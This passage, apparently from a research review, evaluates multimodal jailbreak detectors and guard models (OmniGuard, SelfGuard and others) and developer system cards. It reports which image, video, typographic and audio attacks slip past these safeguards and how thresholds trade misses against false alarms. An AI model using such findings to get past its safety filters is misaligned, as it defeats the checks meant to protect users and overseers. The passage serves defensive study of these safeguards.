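OmniGuard's 7-billion-parameter version flagged 8% of the 150 pairs in SIUO (about 12), and its smaller version flagged 5% (about 8). The average across the 15 systems in the main comparison was 39%. OmniGuard's results are surprising because the OmniGuard paper uses the rooftop photo with "I want to fly" to explain why such a guard is needed.

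The training data may explain this. OmniGuard's only training pairs of text and images came from VLSBench, in which the image is unsafe by itself, so a guard could learn to classify those pairs from the image alone. OmniGuard-7B flagged 71% of VLSBench in Wang and colleagues' test, but it had trained on 2,240 pairs from that benchmark and the test used 2,241, so it had already seen nearly all of them. SIUO requires the model to combine two safe parts, which its training did not require, even though that training covered both modalities.

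Guard training may even have made OmniGuard worse at recognising combined danger. Before that training, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B flagged 29% of the SIUO pairs, though some of those flags were probably luck, since it also flagged most blank images. The training removed the false alarms but added little ability to recognise combined danger.

GuardReasoner-Omni did best on SIUO, at 73%, but it also raised false alarms on harmless images, so it is hard to know how many of the SIUO image-text pairs it flagged because of what they meant. Gemini's 71% is more credible because the model flagged only 2% of ordinary questions about images.

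### Two guards that had never trained on video

Wang and colleagues deliberately left video out of the training data for their own guards. This provides a second test of a new modality, which also measures false alarms. Two of the guards start from Qwen3-Omni-30B and MiniCPM-o-4.5. The table shows the percentage of inputs each flagged before and after training on text, images and audio.

| Input | Qwen3-Omni-30B | MiniCPM-o-4.5 |
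|---|---|---|
| Harmful video alone | 13 → 46 | 15 → 51 |
| Harmful video with text | 68 → 92 | 43 → 93 |
| Harmless video with attack wording | 16 → 37 | 12 → 74 |
| Ordinary question about a video | 4 → 1 | 1 → 2 |

Training made both guards much better at catching harmful videos, but both also raised more false alarms when a harmless video came with suspicious wording. Much of MiniCPM-o-4.5's improvement on video with text could come from responding to the wording. Before training, it flagged harmful inputs 31 points more often than harmless ones with attack wording, and afterwards the gap was 19 points. For Qwen3-Omni-30B, the gap stayed about the same, at 52 points before training and 55 after.

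Wording can't explain the improvement on video alone, because those inputs have no accompanying text. Neither guard flagged any blank videos. So something useful carried over from the other modalities, although the benchmark has no ordinary videos without text to test whether the guards had simply become more likely to flag any video. The training data also included 200 typed requests from Omni-SafetyBench, the benchmark by Pan and colleagues that supplied the videos. Since that benchmark presents the same requests in many forms, some of the videos may have shown requests that the guards had been trained on as text.

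Even after training, both guards missed about half of the harmful videos. Two guards that *had* trained on video did worse, with OmniGuard-7B catching 26% of the same videos and GuardReasoner-Omni-7B catching 8%. These figures come from the paper's table, and the paper's text lists them under the wrong guards. OmniGuard was trained on about 60,000 videos and had an F1 of 91 on another video test.

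Training on a modality therefore doesn't guarantee good results on new examples in it. The results may differ because of what the videos show. OmniGuard's training sets include surveillance footage and pornography, where the danger is in the scene itself. The videos in Omni-SafetyBench represent requests, so the guard has to infer what someone would want help with, and some videos may not make that clear to anyone.

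### SelfGuard: learning from invented attacks

A detector can prepare for unknown attacks by learning what ordinary inputs look like and flagging whatever departs from them. FlowGuard does this with the model's output probabilities. *SelfGuard* (Jing, Guo and colleagues, 2026) combines this approach with artificial attacks, so its detector needs no real harmful examples.

SelfGuard starts from 239 harmless pairs of images and questions, taken from the MM-Vet benchmark. It changes each pair in three ways:

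1. It breaks the match between image and text, for instance by swapping in a question about a different picture.
2. It adds a harmful concept from a prepared list to both the image and the text.
3. It adds a manipulative framing to the question.

A small network then learns to separate the changed pairs from the originals. It works on features from CLIP, a pair of encoders that represent images and text in the same space. For a new input x, it computes a score for each kind of change and adds them up:

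E(x) = αS<sub>mismatch</sub> + βS<sub>framing</sub> + γS<sub>harm</sub>

where α, β and γ are weights derived from training. SelfGuard flags the input if E(x) is above a threshold.

Jing and colleagues tested SelfGuard on attacks from newer benchmarks, on images with adjusted pixels, and on SIUO. The table shows how often each detector ranked a harmful input above a harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. JailDAM also trains on harmless data. HiddenDetect, the detector by Jiang and colleagues, measures how strongly a model leans towards refusal.

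| Test | SelfGuard | JailDAM | HiddenDetect (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMJ-Bench, three kinds of attack | 0.97–0.98 | 0.85–0.92 | 0.88–0.95 |
| Ideator, two sets | 0.96–0.99 | 0.89–0.93 | 0.73–0.94 |
| Adjusted pixels, four strengths | 0.96–1.00 | 0.79–0.89 | 0.98 |
| SIUO | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.66 |

The pixel attacks are the clearest case of a transformation that SelfGuard was not built for, since they resemble none of its three artificial changes. Its 0.85 on SIUO is also impressive for a detector trained without real attacks. But the harmless inputs in the MMJ-Bench, Ideator and SIUO tests came from MM-Vet, which also supplied the training data, so a detector that had only learned to recognise MM-Vet inputs would score well on these tests by flagging everything else.

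Jing and colleagues checked for this by taking the harmless test inputs from another benchmark, SEED-Bench. The score on one set of attacks hardly changed (0.972 compared with 0.977), so familiarity with MM-Vet can't explain everything. They did not repeat the check for SIUO, where it would matter most because SIUO's questions often ask for advice, while MM-Vet's ask what a picture shows. A detector could use that difference to tell them apart without detecting any danger.

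Jing and colleagues also tested images of written words, rendering harmless questions with the same variations in font, size and colour as harmful requests. SelfGuard scored 0.998, while HiddenDetect scored 0.17. That is far below chance, so HiddenDetect usually ranked the harmless images as more dangerous, perhaps because the harmless questions contained alarming words. SelfGuard evidently didn't rely on the typography, but it could still have relied on the typed text that accompanied the images. All the harmless images came with one fixed instruction, so if the harmful images kept their original instruction, the two groups differed in a way unrelated to harm.

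### Harmless inputs can be new too

A detector that looks for unusual inputs is also likely to flag some harmless ones. When Jing and colleagues made the MM-Vet questions longer, more complex or more formulaic, SelfGuard flagged 20% of them. In a separate test of harmless inputs, it flagged 18% of questions with alarming words, 7% of role-play prompts and 4% of poorly matched image-text pairs. JailDAM did much worse on all of these, flagging 82% of the questions with alarming words.

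Other image detectors have the same problem. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) tested several on harmless inputs that resemble attacks. All of them flagged more than 10% of these inputs, and JailGuard flagged 44.5%. The paper also added harmless look-alikes to the training data for text detectors, but this did little to reduce false alarms and sometimes made the detectors miss more attacks.

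The choice of threshold matters a great deal for SelfGuard. Jing and colleagues report precision and recall at several settings, and their percentages fit a test of 218 harmful and 218 harmless inputs. That makes it possible to work out the false positive rates:

| Threshold | Harmful inputs caught | Harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 100% | 34% |
| 0.40 | 98% | 14% |
| 0.45 | 92% | 6% |
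| 0.50 | 69% | 1% |

They conclude that SelfGuard is not overly sensitive to the threshold. Yet raising it from 0.45 to 0.50 makes SelfGuard miss a quarter of the attacks it had caught. A new kind of attack that scored 0.05 lower than those in the test would reduce detection by the same amount, and a developer who has never seen that attack can't set the threshold to allow for it.

SelfGuard's tests cover new examples and some new kinds of attack, all with images and text. They don't cover a new modality, because CLIP can't process sound. Defences generally stop fewer attacks once an attacker can see the results and try again. However, Jing and colleagues, like most of the researchers discussed here, leave tests against attackers who fully adapt to their defence for future work.

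*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) gives a more modest example of a defence that carries over. Its method adds harmless content when an input looks risky. The paper first tested it on attacks that perturb the input, and then on FigStep's images of written requests. The attack success rate on FigStep fell from 28% to 10.5% for Qwen3-VL-2B and from 15% to 7.5% for Qwen3-VL-8B, with almost no loss on ordinary tasks. Between a third and a half of the attacks that had worked before still did. ECSO, which was built for images like these, only reduced the rates to 18.5% and 14%.

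### What developers test before release

The companies that build the largest models have far more test data than academic researchers, and they publish some of their results in system cards or model cards. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) found that models with good scores on standard benchmarks were much less safe under adversarial tests, both with text alone and with images. Strong results on standard tests are therefore not enough to show that a defence works on transformations it was not built for.

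Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, from February 2026, gives the safety of answers to images only as a change of 0.33 percentage points from Gemini 3.0 Pro. Without a starting figure, readers can't tell how often either model answers harmful images.

Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5, also from 2026, responded harmlessly to a high share of harmful single-turn requests and seldom refused harmless ones. In longer conversations it behaved much like Opus 4.8. These results show how safety varies with the length of a conversation, but not how it varies with the form of a request.

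OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of disallowed requests that combine text and images. Astra generally gave safe responses more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. It did worse on hateful content, but the difference was small enough to be chance. The section on images does not compare these requests with typed versions, so it can't show whether changing the modality weakens Astra's refusals. It also does not report how often Astra refuses harmless images.

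OpenAI tested new kinds of attack more directly with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. Half of the prompts in its fixed tests came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. Astra refused a high share of them without the separate filters that protect the public version. This tests generalisation better than most academic papers do, but the section on jailbreaks describes the attacks only in general terms and doesn't mention images or audio.

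OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (July 2026) covers voice models and gives more detail. OpenAI tested the models on recordings that users had agreed to share and on synthetic speech made from written prompts. The table compares the safety scores of GPT-Live-1 and the voice model it replaced, with 1 being the best possible score.

| Subject | Real recordings: old → new | Synthetic speech: old → new |
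|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 → 0.97 | 0.63 → 0.97 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 → 0.96 | 0.72 → 0.98 |
| Mental health | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.57 → 0.84 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 → 0.82 | 0.72 → 0.91 |

On mental health and emotional reliance, the new model improved a lot with synthetic speech but not with real recordings, where its drop on emotional reliance was not statistically significant. OpenAI says the real conversations are often longer and more ambiguous, and warns that good results on synthetic prompts may not carry over to actual use. The same warning applies to OmniGuard's spoken copies of typed prompts.

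The comparison also favours the new model. OpenAI built the test that used real recordings around cases the older models had handled badly, and aimed the synthetic prompts at areas where it expected weak responses. The new model could score higher on the first test partly because it makes mistakes on different cases.

The card does not report results for typed versions of the same requests or how often the model refused harmless speech. OpenAI's testers also tried altering the audio, as Kumar and colleagues did in the October 2025 experiments. OpenAI reports that later rounds of testing confirmed its fixes for the problems the testers had found, but it does not publish a success rate for the altered recordings.
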